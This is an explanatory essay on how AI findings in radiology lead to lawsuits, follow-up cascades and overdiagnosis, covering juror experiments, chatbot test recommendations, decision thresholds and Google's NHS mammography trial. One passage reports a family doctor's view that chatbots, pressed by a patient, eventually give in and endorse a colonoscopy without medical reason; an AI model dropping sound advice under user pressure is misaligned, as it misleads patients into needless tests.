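A flagged finding helps or harms a patient only through how people respond to it. The radiologist may dismiss it, a family doctor may order another scan to be safe, and the patient may ask a chatbot what the report means. Each response can be biased towards more testing for reasons that have little to do with the chance of disease, such as a doctor's fear of a lawsuit.

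### Jurors and the radiologist who missed what AI found

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how AI might affect such lawsuits in an experiment that *NEJM AI* published in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in one of two invented cases. The radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain in one case and a lung cancer in the other, where the patient died after a delay in treatment.

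Participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, the legal standard of a reasonably careful doctor. Those who answered no were siding with the patient. Each person read one of five versions, which differed only in the details about AI. The percentages come from AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| Sided with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
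|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew that 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and jurors knew that 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI correctly flagged the abnormality that the radiologist had missed, the share of jurors who sided against the radiologist rose by 17 percentage points in the brain case and 14 in the cancer case, although the radiologist had made the same mistake in every version. When the AI missed it too, jurors judged the radiologist about as they did when there was no AI.

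Telling jurors the error rates clearly helped the radiologist in the brain case. In the cancer case the changes were in the same direction, but only about 130 people read each version, so the changes could easily be due to chance. Bernstein thinks that people tend to assume AI gets everything right, and that seeing the error rates reminds them it doesn't.

Jurors may also have misunderstood the figures. If half of an AI system's flags for a rare condition like a brain bleed are right, a flag is a strong warning and gives a radiologist good reason to look again. Jurors may have taken 50% to mean that the software was no better than a coin toss. The 1% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because if 1% of patients have a bleed, software that never flags anybody is wrong in only 1% of its negative results.

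More than half of the jurors blamed the radiologist even without AI. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's explanation that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality, jurors can see it too and struggle to excuse an expert who missed it. An AI flag probably makes jurors even less forgiving, because it proves that the abnormality was detectable at the time.

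### Why dismissing a weak flag is risky for the doctor

In LungIMPACT, the English trial of AI on chest X-rays, expert reviewers rejected some of the AI's nodule flags, and doctors later diagnosed lung cancer after 2.6% of those X-rays. At that rate, if a radiologist rejects 1,000 such flags, 26 patients will later be diagnosed with lung cancer. The other 974 will avoid a needless CT scan, though hardly any of them will ever know it. Some of the 26 tumours may have been elsewhere on the image or too small to see, but a lawyer could still show that the AI flagged the X-ray and the radiologist overruled it. Sending all 1,000 patients for CT removes most of the legal risk and has almost no downside for the radiologist.

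Lawyers can only use an AI warning if the hospital has kept it. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions store AI findings permanently with the images. It also cites a survey of breast radiologists in which more than 52% said fear of a lawsuit was a source of stress. In Penn State Health News' *How AI integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026), Baird said that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that this causes patients anxiety and extra tests.

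However, the experiment tested only lawsuits in which the patient was ill, so it can't show how jurors would treat a radiologist who followed a false flag and sent a healthy person for a biopsy that collapsed a lung. If they judged that radiologist equally harshly, the incentives would be more balanced.

The percentages also cannot predict real verdicts, because participants read a short summary and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and have to agree. A patient would normally also have to prove that the missed finding caused the harm, and most malpractice cases settle out of court. Still, lawyers consider how a jury might decide when they negotiate settlements, and doctors may order extra tests because they fear a lawsuit, even an unlikely one.

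Bernstein's group has since tested a possible remedy in an experiment published in *Nature Health* in March 2026. The 282 participants read a version of the brain case in which AI had flagged the scan. Nearly 75% sided against a radiologist who looked at the scan once, after the flag. Only 53% did so when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI result. Hospitals could give radiologists some protection by having them record their own reading first, as the "safety net" in the larger German mammography study did. But reading twice takes time, and according to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether it would help when the AI misses the abnormality.

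Clear guidelines might protect doctors as well. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had Americans judge a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's treatment advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults and added German adults and doctors. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after a doctor chose a chemotherapy dose, then rated from 1 to 7 how reasonable the choice was.

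When the AI recommended the standard dose, the Americans gave doctors who accepted the advice an average rating of 5.45 and doctors who rejected it 4.74. When it recommended a non-standard dose, the ratings were almost the same, at 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting. The 248 German doctors also rated accepting standard advice above rejecting it, and did not clearly favor either choice when the advice was non-standard. Their views matter because German courts rely heavily on medical experts instead of juries.

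A radiologist who dismisses a flag on a tiny lung nodule because guidelines advise leaving such nodules alone is in effect rejecting non-standard advice. These results suggest that jurors might not hold that against the radiologist. But the results are about chemotherapy doses, which doctors choose deliberately, and people may be less forgiving of a missed cancer.

### How often a wrong flag changes a doctor's mind

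AI also influences radiologists when no lawsuit is possible. In a 2023 pilot study, Bernstein and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times and decide whether each patient needed a CT scan. The radiologists first worked without AI. In the other three readings, they saw results that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made these results wrong for 12 of the X-rays.

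Eight of the 12 wrong results were false alarms. The radiologists recommended an unnecessary CT for 51% of these without AI, 81% when they saw the false flag and believed the result would be deleted, and 86% when they believed the hospital would keep it on file. Fear of leaving evidence may explain the last five points or so, but most of the increase came from the flag itself. The other four were false reassurances, which raised the share of abnormal X-rays that the radiologists failed to follow up from 3% to 33%. The exact percentages are uncertain with so few readers and altered images.

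Experience gives radiologists some protection against wrong AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating that the radiologists thought came from AI. The least experienced readers chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and about 46%. The least experienced were also the most easily swayed by suggestions that were too high, which is the error that leads to needless biopsies.

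Some experiments find that doctors trust AI too much, but Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists reading chest X-rays gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own opinion, perhaps partly because they saw a probability for each disease, which is easier to discount than a yes-or-no answer.

Results from real clinics fall in between. In the larger German mammography study, radiologists dismissed many of the safety-net alerts. Of the women they recalled because of an alert, more than a third had cancer. That is a good yield for breast screening, and it suggests that radiologists can tell useful alerts from useless ones when the alerts are rare and appear after they have read the images themselves.

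### What doctors report about cascades

Once a finding is in the report, another doctor usually has to decide what to do about it. In *Cascades of Care After Incidental Findings in a US National Survey*, Ganguli, Simpkin and colleagues (2019) asked American internists about their experience with such findings. The survey went to 991 doctors, and the results come from 376 of them, weighted to represent the membership of their professional society.

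Almost all the doctors surveyed (99.4%) had seen an incidental finding set off a cascade. Most (77%) had seen one lead to an invasive test, and about half had seen one put a patient in hospital. Among their patients, 68% reported psychological harm, 65% the burden of treatment, 58% financial harm and 28% dissatisfaction with care. Fewer reported physical harm (16%), damage to relationships or social standing (9%) or a death (about 0.2%). The doctors also reported effects on themselves, mostly wasted time, frustration and anxiety.

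These are shares of doctors, so they don't show how often a cascade harms a patient. The doctors' answers about their most recent cascade are more useful for that. Of the cascades that revealed nothing important, 86.5% caused some harm to the patient or the doctor, as did 81.8% of those that revealed something important. "Harm" here includes a doctor's frustration, so these percentages overstate the danger to patients. But they suggest that a cascade often causes some harm even when it reveals something important.

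About 91% of the doctors had also seen at least one cascade reveal something important that they could act on, and 59% had seen one reveal a cancer. But more doctors saw fruitless cascades at least monthly (31%) than useful ones (15%).

Among doctors who had investigated their most recent incidental finding, 59% did so because it seemed clinically important, 44% because of the norms of their practice or community, 31% because they worried about a lawsuit and 20% because the patient asked (they could give more than one reason). About 2% of all the doctors had ever faced a lawsuit over missed follow-up of an incidental finding, although such lawsuits may be rare because doctors fear them.

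More than half of the doctors knew of no guideline for the finding they had just dealt with. The remedy they chose most often (66.5%) was evidence-based advice in the radiology or laboratory report on what to do next. Such advice would be fairly easy to add to AI software, but the options would need to include doing nothing.

### Important findings that nobody follows up

More than half of Americans with an incidental lung nodule don't get the recommended follow-up, and emergency departments are especially prone to losing track of findings. For example, a CT scan after a fall might show no injury but reveal a mass on the kidney, and the doctor who ordered the scan may never see the patient again. In *Neoplastic Incidentalomas in the Emergency Department*, 72% of patients with an incidental tumour went straight home, and most discharge summaries contained no follow-up plan. The researchers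 estimated that 15–20% of the cases might be overdiagnosis. If that is roughly right, most of these patients needed at least a decision about what to do.

Software can help by reading radiologists' reports instead of the images. Domingo and colleagues (2022) described a system at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago that searched reports for recommended follow-up of lung and adrenal findings, then reminded the doctor who had ordered the scan. In 13 months it screened more than 570,000 imaging studies and flagged about 29,000, and staff tracked more than 2,400 follow-ups to completion. Some follow-ups were not yet due, which lowers the completed share. Domingo and colleagues did not test whether patients were better off.

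Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can do the same job without special training. Woo and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 search 430 radiology reports from emergency patients for incidental findings that might need action. It caught 99.3% of them, and 73.6% of its flags were correct. This is much better than most AI systems do on images, partly because a radiologist has already interpreted the images. GPT-4 also wrote summaries for the patients, most of which needed little or no editing, but in 2.8% of cases the text included recommendations that GPT-4 had inferred without a specific source.

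Tracking software makes follow-up more reliable whether or not the follow-up is worthwhile. If a radiologist recommends a scan out of caution, the system will keep reminding the doctor until somebody orders it. A good system would let the doctor close the case by recording that the patient knows about the finding and has declined more tests.

### Language models and unnecessary tests

Patients now ask chatbots about their symptoms and test results, so it matters whether the models advise against a test when they should. Dean Ariel, Guy Laban and Stav Andelman tested this in a study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2026. *מודלי שפה ממליצים רק לעתים רחוקות על בדיקות מיותרות* (בליזובסקי, 2026), an Israeli science news report, explains the design. The researchers wrote 225 clinical scenarios based on 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign in which medical societies list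 tests and treatments that doctors should usually avoid. In some scenarios the patient needed no test or treatment, and in matching ones the researchers added details that justified it, so a model could not do well by always advising against it.

Six commercial models did well overall, recommending an unnecessary test or treatment in 5.4% of cases and wrongly advising against a necessary one in 0.6%. But Swan (2026), in *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests*, reports that they recommended two disputed tests unnecessarily much more often: an electrocardiogram in 28.3% of responses about low-risk patients, and a thyroid ultrasound in 42.8% of cases with a small nodule found by accident.

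If each of the 15 recommendations supplied an equal share of the responses, those two tests would account for almost nine-tenths of the unnecessary advice, and the other 13 would have an average rate below 1%. The low overall rate is therefore little reassurance to somebody with a small thyroid nodule, for whom an ultrasound could start the cascade that led so many Koreans to surgery. Rates of unnecessary advice also varied by chatbot, from below 10% to 80% on identical cases, according to Laban.

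Ariel thinks the models learned both restraint and doctors' doubts from the medical literature. That fits the results, although Choosing Wisely is a well-known public list, and models may be less likely to recommend a test that appears on it.

The results were less favourable in a study of real patients. Dvir Aran, Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and colleagues gave 24 AI systems the notes from 200 American outpatient and emergency visits and asked for a treatment plan. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) reports that the tests and referrals in the AI plans averaged $314 per visit, compared with $97 for the doctors' plans. In the two-thirds of visits where the doctor had ordered no tests, every AI system recommended some, often a standard panel. Systems built for medicine were no more restrained than general chatbots. Telling the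 systems to consider cost only partly closed the gap with the doctors.

The task probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. The Israeli scenarios each centred on one questionable test, whereas the American systems had to write a whole plan, and an extra blood test makes a plan look more thorough. A patient's question "what should I do about this?" is closer to the American task. The American comparison has a weakness, because it treats the doctor's plan as the benchmark. Some of the extra tests may have been useful, and the doctors had examined the patients, which the AI systems could not. However, the $314 covers only the tests and referrals in the plan, not the cost of any follow-up they led to.

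*Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared models with doctors in deciding whether patients could look after themselves, whether they needed a visit, and whether they needed tests or referrals. Most models were about as accurate as the doctors on the basic cases, but several advised self-care much less often.

A model that recommends too many tests can still omit an important one. For example, it can suggest a routine blood panel for everyone but omit the scan that a particular patient needs. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* describes research in which failures to recommend an important test or treatment made up 76.6% of the models' severely harmful errors. Training models simply to recommend fewer tests could therefore make such omissions more common.

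The Israeli researchers did not test what happens when a patient insists. In *שואלים את הצ'אט אם להיבדק?* (גואטה, 2026), Ariel, who is also a family doctor, gave the example of someone who has had stomach pain for two weeks and wants a colonoscopy without a medical reason for one. He said that models have become much better at keeping to their advice when they detect a possible danger, but that a user can eventually get them to change it. A patient who gets a chatbot to agree may then take its advice to a doctor. In Ganguli and colleagues' survey, a fifth of the doctors who investigated an incidental finding did so partly because the patient had asked.

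## Setting the point at which an AI system should report a finding

A hospital can choose how likely a disease must be before the software flags it, though it has little control over how jurors, doctors and chatbots respond to the flag. Since the 1970s, doctors have had a formula for this kind of choice, which compares the benefit of acting on a suspicion when the patient is sick with the harm when the patient is healthy. The original version leaves out overdiagnosis, which can change the result completely.

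### The treatment threshold

Two American doctors, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, introduced the formula in 1975 for a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient without being sure of the diagnosis. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, set out the derivation, which runs as follows:

1. B is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it.
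2. H is how much worse off a healthy patient is with treatment than without it.
3. If the probability of disease is p, treatment has an expected benefit of p × B and an expected harm of (1 − p) × H.
4. Treatment is worthwhile when the benefit is larger, which happens when:

p > H ÷ (H + B)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of B to H. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a doctor who thinks missing a cancer is four times as bad as doing an unnecessary invasive procedure. That doctor's threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. One can also choose the threshold by deciding how many procedures are acceptable for each correct diagnosis. *Determining the Target Population That Would Most Benefit from Screening* equates 10 liver biopsies per diagnosis with a threshold of 10%.

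Most doctors do this weighing by intuition. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, they may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain that a patient has lung cancer before starting chemotherapy.

An AI flag usually leads to a test rather than straight to treatment. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer added a testing threshold, the probability of disease below which the doctor should neither test nor treat, and a higher threshold, above which the doctor should treat without testing first. The testing threshold can be very low. Suppose treating a sick patient gains 100 points and treating a healthy one loses 20. If no further test is available, the doctor should treat only when the probability of disease is above about 17%. If a follow-up scan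 takes away half a point, detects 90% of disease and wrongly suggests disease in 5% of healthy people, it is worth doing when that probability is above about 1.6%.

For a flag, H is the average harm that the whole follow-up does to a person without the disease. It can include the money spent, the worry, and the appointments that other patients lose, since *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* counts all of these as costs.

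### Decision curve analysis

Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin built on the same idea in 2006 to compare tests. Their method, decision curve analysis, gives each test a score called net benefit. *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* defines it as:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × (t ÷ (1 − t))

Here n is the number of people tested and t is the threshold probability. The last term is the weight given to each false alarm. At a threshold of 1% it is 1/99, so 99 false alarms cancel out one detected cancer.

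In the earlier hypothetical set of 1,000 scans, 10 are from people with cancer. At the strict setting, the system flags 6 of those 10 and 20 healthy people, while at the lower setting it flags 9 of the 10 and about 150 healthy people.

| Threshold probability | False alarms that cancel out one cancer | Net benefit per 1,000, strict setting | Net benefit per 1,000, lower setting |
|---|---|---|---|
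| 1% | 99 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| 2% | 49 | 5.6 | 5.9 |
| 5% | 19 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 9 | 3.8 | −7.7 |

The lower setting is better for anyone who would accept more than about 43 extra false alarms to find one more cancer, and the stricter setting is better for everyone else. A decision curve plots these scores over a range of thresholds, so people with different values can find the result that applies to them. *Circulating Thioredoxin 1 as an Adjunct to Mammography for Breast Cancer Detection*, a study of a blood test, uses thresholds from 1% to 30%. At 30%, just over two false alarms offset the benefit of finding one cancer.

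Like sensitivity, net benefit counts every detected cancer as equally worth finding, so harmless extra cancers raise it too.

### Adding overdiagnosis

Suppose that a share q of the real disease is indolent, and that treating an indolent case does harm D. Finding real disease then has an average value of (1 − q)B − qD, and a flag is worth raising only if:

p × [(1 − q)B − qD] > (1 − p) × H

The table uses illustrative values. Finding a dangerous cancer in time adds 100 points, treating a harmless one subtracts 20, and following up a false alarm subtracts 1.

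| Share of real disease that is indolent (q) | Average value of finding real disease | Threshold for raising a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 1.0% |
| 20% | 76 | 1.3% |
| 50% | 40 | 2.4% |
| 80% | 4 | 20% |
| 90% | −8 | No flag is worthwhile |

When 20% of the disease is indolent, the reporting threshold hardly changes. At 90%, even a perfect detector would do harm, because the average correct diagnosis leaves the patient worse off. This happens whenever the indolent share, q, exceeds B ÷ (B + D), which is 83% with these values. The indolent share is probably above 83% for small papillary thyroid cancers and almost certainly below it for ductal pancreatic cancer.

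Gentler treatment can move the tipping point, unlike greater accuracy. If monitoring harmless cancers instead of operating on them cut D from 20 to 5 without reducing the benefit, the tipping point would rise to 95%. A flag would then be worthwhile at probabilities above about 15%, even when 90% of the disease is indolent. Active surveillance of low-grade prostate cancer therefore strengthens the case for reporting suspicious areas, if men accept it.

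The right threshold depends on q, the share of indolent disease among the extra cases that a lower threshold would add. These cases tend to be fainter and smaller than the rest. If 20% of all detected cancers are indolent but 60% of the extra ones are, the right threshold for adding them is 3.4%, not the 1.3% based on the overall share.

Djulbegovic and colleagues offer a simpler formula for software that predicts an event, such as a heart attack, instead of detecting a disease. They argue that the classic formula counts the event twice if "disease" means the event that treatment should prevent. Under their version, a patient should be treated when their risk of the event exceeds the harm of treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. For example, if a drug prevents a fifth of heart attacks and causes an equally bad side effect in 2 people per 1,000, it is worth taking when the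 patient's risk of a heart attack is above 1%. This version needs no estimate of q, because the risk of a heart attack already accounts for people whose diseased arteries would never have harmed them. It suits models trained on patients' outcomes, though developers rarely have the data to build those for cancer.

### How well anyone knows the numbers

H is the easiest quantity to measure. Within a year or so, a hospital can count the scans, biopsies and complications among flagged people who turn out to be healthy, although it still has to decide how much weight to give a month of worry. Doctors know roughly how often treatment causes each complication, which gives them the medical part of D, but patients differ in how much they would mind those complications.

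B is much less certain, because measuring it takes a randomised trial of earlier diagnosis, and no such trial exists for most of the diseases that AI can now look for on routine scans. Reassurance may not add much to B, even though most follow-up tests bring good news. Waite, Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology*, cite a meta-analysis of 14 randomised trials which found that testing people whose symptoms were unlikely to mean serious illness did very little to reduce their anxiety.

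Estimates of q for breast cancers found by screening range from about 10% to more than 50%. With the illustrative values, that range moves the threshold only from 1.1% to 2.4%. The uncertainty matters far more for a disease near the tipping point, where a small change in q determines whether to look for the disease at all.

### Google's mammography system in the NHS

Developers often set the threshold by how many patients the software would recall. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google did this with a mammography system in the NHS. The researchers first ran the software on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five screening services, with 39 months of follow-up. It caught 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was slightly lower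 (94.3% against 95.2%). Both sensitivities look low because the researchers also counted cancers found over the next three years, including at the next screening.

For each service, the researchers used older mammograms to choose the most sensitive setting that staff could cope with. They then ran the software live, without affecting anybody's care, on 9,266 cases at 12 London sites between November 2023 and February 2024. The table shows the share of women whom the software and the first human reader would have recalled.

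| | First reader, original threshold | AI, original threshold | First reader, after the change | AI, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 3.8% | 11.3% | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Service 2 | 5.3% | 12.3% | 4.7% | 10.0% |

At the original threshold, the software flagged two to three times as many women for recall as the human reader did. After about two weeks, the researchers made the threshold stricter. They aimed to keep the AI's recall rate no more than 2 percentage points above the first reader's, and the number of disputed cases going to arbitration below 2.5 times the usual level. Service 1 narrowly met the recall target, but at service 2 the AI's recall rate was still more than 5 percentage points above the first reader's.

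The software ranked mammograms by risk equally well in both phases, with an AUC of 0.98 per breast. Only the cut-off was wrong, so a hospital that checked the AUC alone would not have noticed the problem.

Kelly and colleagues had tuned the threshold on mammograms about eight years older than those the software read in live use. Clinics had since bought newer machines, and already in the older data the software recalled 10.9% of women scanned on one newer model, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor. Human readers had also come to recall a smaller share of women without cancer, and the mix of patients varied from week to week.

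A hospital can measure recall rates within days, whereas cancer outcomes take years. But a recall target limits the workload without measuring what the extra recalls achieve. Two services could both stay within 2 percentage points of the human reader's recall rate while one found mostly dangerous cancers and the other mostly harmless ones.

In a simulation with past mammograms, a human reader working with the AI found 231 cancers that two human readers had missed, and missed 40 that the two readers had found. Kelly and colleagues classified 93% of the 231 as high risk. But their definition of high risk covered all invasive cancers, including slow-growing ones, so the figure is weak evidence about overdiagnosis.

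The scores also did not match probabilities of cancer exactly, so a hospital could not just enter 1.3% as the threshold. Kelly and colleagues suggest that future work could add a calibration step to convert each score into a probability, which might make it easier to set thresholds at different sites.

A threshold can also determine which scans people never read. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations in which radiologists would read only the scans that AI rated as high risk. This would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. The harm from missing these cancers depends on how many of them were indolent.

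### Why a cut-off does not travel

Even with the same machines and the same type of patient, a cut-off that suits one population can be wrong for another with a different base rate. For any given score, Bayes' rule gives:

new odds of disease = old odds × (odds at the new base rate ÷ odds at the old base rate)

Suppose a developer chooses the score that corresponds to a 2% chance of disease in a clinic where 1% of patients have it. In a specialist clinic where 5% have it, the same score corresponds to a chance of nearly 10%. Among healthy volunteers, of whom 0.1% have it, the chance is 0.2%. If follow-up is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 1.3%, the specialist clinic should also flag some patients with lower scores, and the cut-off for volunteers needs to be much higher.

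This correction assumes that the disease looks the same in both groups, which it often doesn't. Patients with symptoms tend to have larger tumours than people who come for screening. NHS guidance for developers says that a product may be more effective in one group than in the other, and that the evidence requirements therefore differ.

The share of disease that is indolent, q, can also differ between populations, as it did between Taiwanese women and American smokers in lung screening. The cut-off should be stricter when the base rate is lower or q is higher.

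### Who should choose the threshold

Researchers can estimate how often each outcome happens, but they can't determine from their expertise alone how many false alarms are worth accepting to find one cancer. Patients and the public should have the main say in that decision, and a screening committee or hospital can then use it to set a threshold for each disease. Developers have a commercial interest in finding more, and radiologists may face a lawsuit if they miss something, so neither should set the threshold alone.

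EDITH, the large English mammography trial, has made part of this choice publicly. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), treats detecting at least 1 extra cancer per 1,000 women as a meaningful gain and up to 2 extra recalls per 1,000 as acceptable. The researchers consulted patient representatives about the recall limit and took the cancer figure from the Swedish trial.

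If AI support only just met both conditions, it would cause about one extra false alarm for each extra cancer. Ordinary screening at the five services in Google's study produced about four false alarms for each cancer. The trial's conditions therefore limit false alarms strictly, but they set no comparable limit on overdiagnosis. A patient panel could also be asked about overdiagnosis, for example how many women it would accept being treated unnecessarily to save one life.

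### Proposals for limiting or grading flags

One proposal is to report only findings that doctors can act on. This excludes diseases for which B is close to zero because early treatment doesn't help. But doctors can act on almost any lump, as Korean surgeons did with small thyroid cancers, so the rule is useful only if acting early improves the outcome. The rule may also exclude untreatable diseases that some patients would want to know about so they have time to plan. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* extends the threshold idea to telling patients about such a disease.

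A hospital could also vary the threshold with the patient's risk. The UK National Screening Committee (2026) already distinguishes between risk groups. In March 2026 it confirmed its recommendation of PSA tests every two years for men aged 45 to 61 who have a harmful BRCA2 variant and a family history of certain cancers. It recommended against screening all men or targeting any other risk group. Software could apply the same reasoning to individuals by combining the image with age, smoking and family history.

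The threshold could also depend on the patient's wishes. In Djulbegovic and colleagues' formula, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much as the average person has a threshold twice as high. But UK Biobank found it difficult in practice to learn, before the scan, what people want.

Another option is to report a finding with its probability. Waite and colleagues give the example of a 4 cm simple ovarian cyst in a woman past the menopause. A radiologist might write "cancer cannot be excluded", which is alarming and tells the doctor little. The radiologist could instead use O-RADS, a standard scale that classes the cyst as almost certainly benign, with a risk of important cancer below 0.5%. In 2025 an expert panel of the American College of Radiology proposed fixed meanings for such terms, including "very likely" for a probability above 95% and "equivocal" for 25–75%.

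Numbers would be more useful than words for most AI flags, because doctors often need to distinguish between probabilities such as 0.5% and 5%. The software would first need to be well calibrated. Reports should also separate the chance that a lump is cancer from the chance that the cancer would ever do harm. If a patient has a 40% chance of cancer, and 90% of such cancers are indolent, the chance of a dangerous cancer is 4%. Even with these numbers, a fearful doctor or patient may act on any probability above zero.

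*Can we revolutionize diagnostic imaging by keeping Pandora's box closed?* (Kwee, Yakar and colleagues, 2023) makes the most radical proposal, which is to use AI to hide organs unrelated to the reason for the scan. On a CT scan for kidney stones, the software would black out the liver, gallbladder, pancreas, spleen and bones before the radiologist saw it, so the radiologist would not have to decide whether to report a finding there. The hospital would keep the full scan in its archive in case a doctor needed it later.

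They compare this with blood tests, where a laboratory could measure many substances in one tube but measures only those the doctor orders. They also suggest charging for each organ examined, so that doctors think harder about what they are looking for. The method is less suitable when the cause of the symptoms could be almost anywhere. For suspected appendicitis, for example, they would hide only the bones.

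One of their patients illustrates the harm they hope to avoid. A 72-year-old woman had a chest CT for respiratory symptoms, and it showed an unclear spot in her liver. Two tissue samples and a nuclear scan were inconclusive. After four more MRI scans and three years without change, her doctors decided the spot was benign.

Hiding a whole organ is too crude, however, because it conceals an aneurysm about to burst as well as a harmless cyst. Under the threshold formula, the aneurysm would be worth reporting even at a low probability. A hospital could avoid many needless flags by switching off individual AI detectors, such as one for small thyroid nodules, while the radiologist continues to look at the whole image. Radiologists would still notice incidental findings, but AI would not add thousands more. Kwee and colleagues propose randomly assigning patients to full or partly hidden scans and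 comparing how long and how well they live. The same design would work for testing the effect of switching off detectors, and patients might be more willing to take part.

### Silence and the patient's right to know

Suppose the software gives a patient a 0.8% chance of pancreatic cancer, and the hospital does not report it because its threshold is 1%. Two years later the patient dies of the cancer, and the family finds the score in the records. They could reasonably object that the hospital had information about the patient's body and decided for the patient that it was not worth sharing. Kwee and colleagues acknowledge that the vast majority of patients want radiologists to find everything. A court might also find the hospital negligent, and the jury experiments suggest that many people would side with the family.

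One reply is that a score below the threshold isn't really a finding. The software gives every scan a score for each disease it checks, and hardly any of those scores is exactly zero. If a hospital had to disclose each one, a patient could leave with a list of 146 small risks and little idea of what to do. In this example, more than 99 out of 100 patients with the same score would not have pancreatic cancer, and searching for it would have harmed some of them.

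Kwee and colleagues quote the epidemiologists Archie Cochrane and Walter Holland, who argued in 1971 that a doctor whose patient asks for help can only do their best with existing knowledge, but a doctor who starts an unrequested search for disease should have conclusive evidence that it can help. On this view, a hospital needs more justification for running an extra detector than for leaving it off. Kwee and colleagues note that unrequested searches don't clearly meet any of the ten screening principles that the World Health Organization published in 1968.

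This argument works better for a search that never took place than for a result already in the records. If a radiologist sees a mass that is probably dangerous, keeping quiet because the patient came about something else would be indefensible. Thyroid nodules are a less clear case. At Kwee and colleagues' hospital in Groningen, many radiologists leave them out of their reports when the CT was for another reason. This probably spares many patients an operation, but the patients have no say in the decision.

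Asking patients to agree that some findings will go unreported is better than withholding those findings without telling them. Before the scan, the hospital could explain which diseases it looks for and which it leaves out, and let patients choose a wider search. It could also give them their scores on request. Epstein, Korones and Quill made a similar distinction in 2010, arguing that doctors should hold back distressing information if it has no obvious benefit and the patient hasn't asked for it. A patient who does ask should get an answer, with a clear explanation of what follow-up might involve.

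The current standard of care requires radiologists to examine the whole scan, so hiding organs would expose them to lawsuits. Kwee and colleagues think the courts might accept this practice only after a very large study showed that patients were better off. Leaving an optional detector off is easier to defend while most hospitals don't have one. If such detectors became routine, a published national rule would probably protect doctors better than each hospital's own policy.

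### What regulators and professional bodies ask for

Waite and colleagues describe a scale that Fryback and Thornbury proposed in 1991 for judging medical imaging. At successive levels, a test produces a clear image, identifies disease accurately, changes the diagnosis, changes the treatment, improves the patient's outcome and benefits society. A test that succeeds at one level may fail at the next, and most imaging research does not go beyond accuracy.

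The UK NSC (2026) requires convincing evidence at the highest levels before it recommends a screening programme. The evidence must show that early intervention improves outcomes and that the programme does more good than harm at a reasonable cost. The UK NSC says that a promising test is not enough, and it names overdiagnosis as one of the harms.

The requirements are more flexible for a new test within an existing programme. The UK NSC (2026) expects developers to show that the test measures what it should, works in the people invited for screening, and has acceptable effects on the whole pathway, from invitation to treatment. The new test must be better in some way, but that could mean cheaper or easier to use. This flexibility is sensible for AI that reads mammograms, since trials have already shown that mammography saves lives. However, the requirements do not specify how much evidence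 about overdiagnosis is enough.

UK NSC's *Guidance on evaluating AI for use in breast screening* (2022) asks what would follow if AI found cancers that would never have harmed women. UK NSC's *Use of AI in breast cancer screening* reports that a review the committee commissioned in 2021 concluded that the evidence was too limited in quality and quantity to recommend AI for classifying mammograms. In March 2026 a health minister, Baroness Merron, told Parliament that the government had still not completed a formal assessment, although she was optimistic about the technology (Parallel Parliament's *Breast Cancer*, 2026).

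The US FDA mostly assesses AI image readers for accuracy. They usually reach the American market through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one already on sale. For detection software, companies typically submit the program's error rates and often a study of how doctors perform with and without it. The FDA does not normally require a trial showing that patients live longer or avoid unnecessary treatment. It can approve planned changes in advance, which could allow a company to adjust a threshold without a new application. That would help with the kind of shift Google encountered, but not with overdiagnosis.

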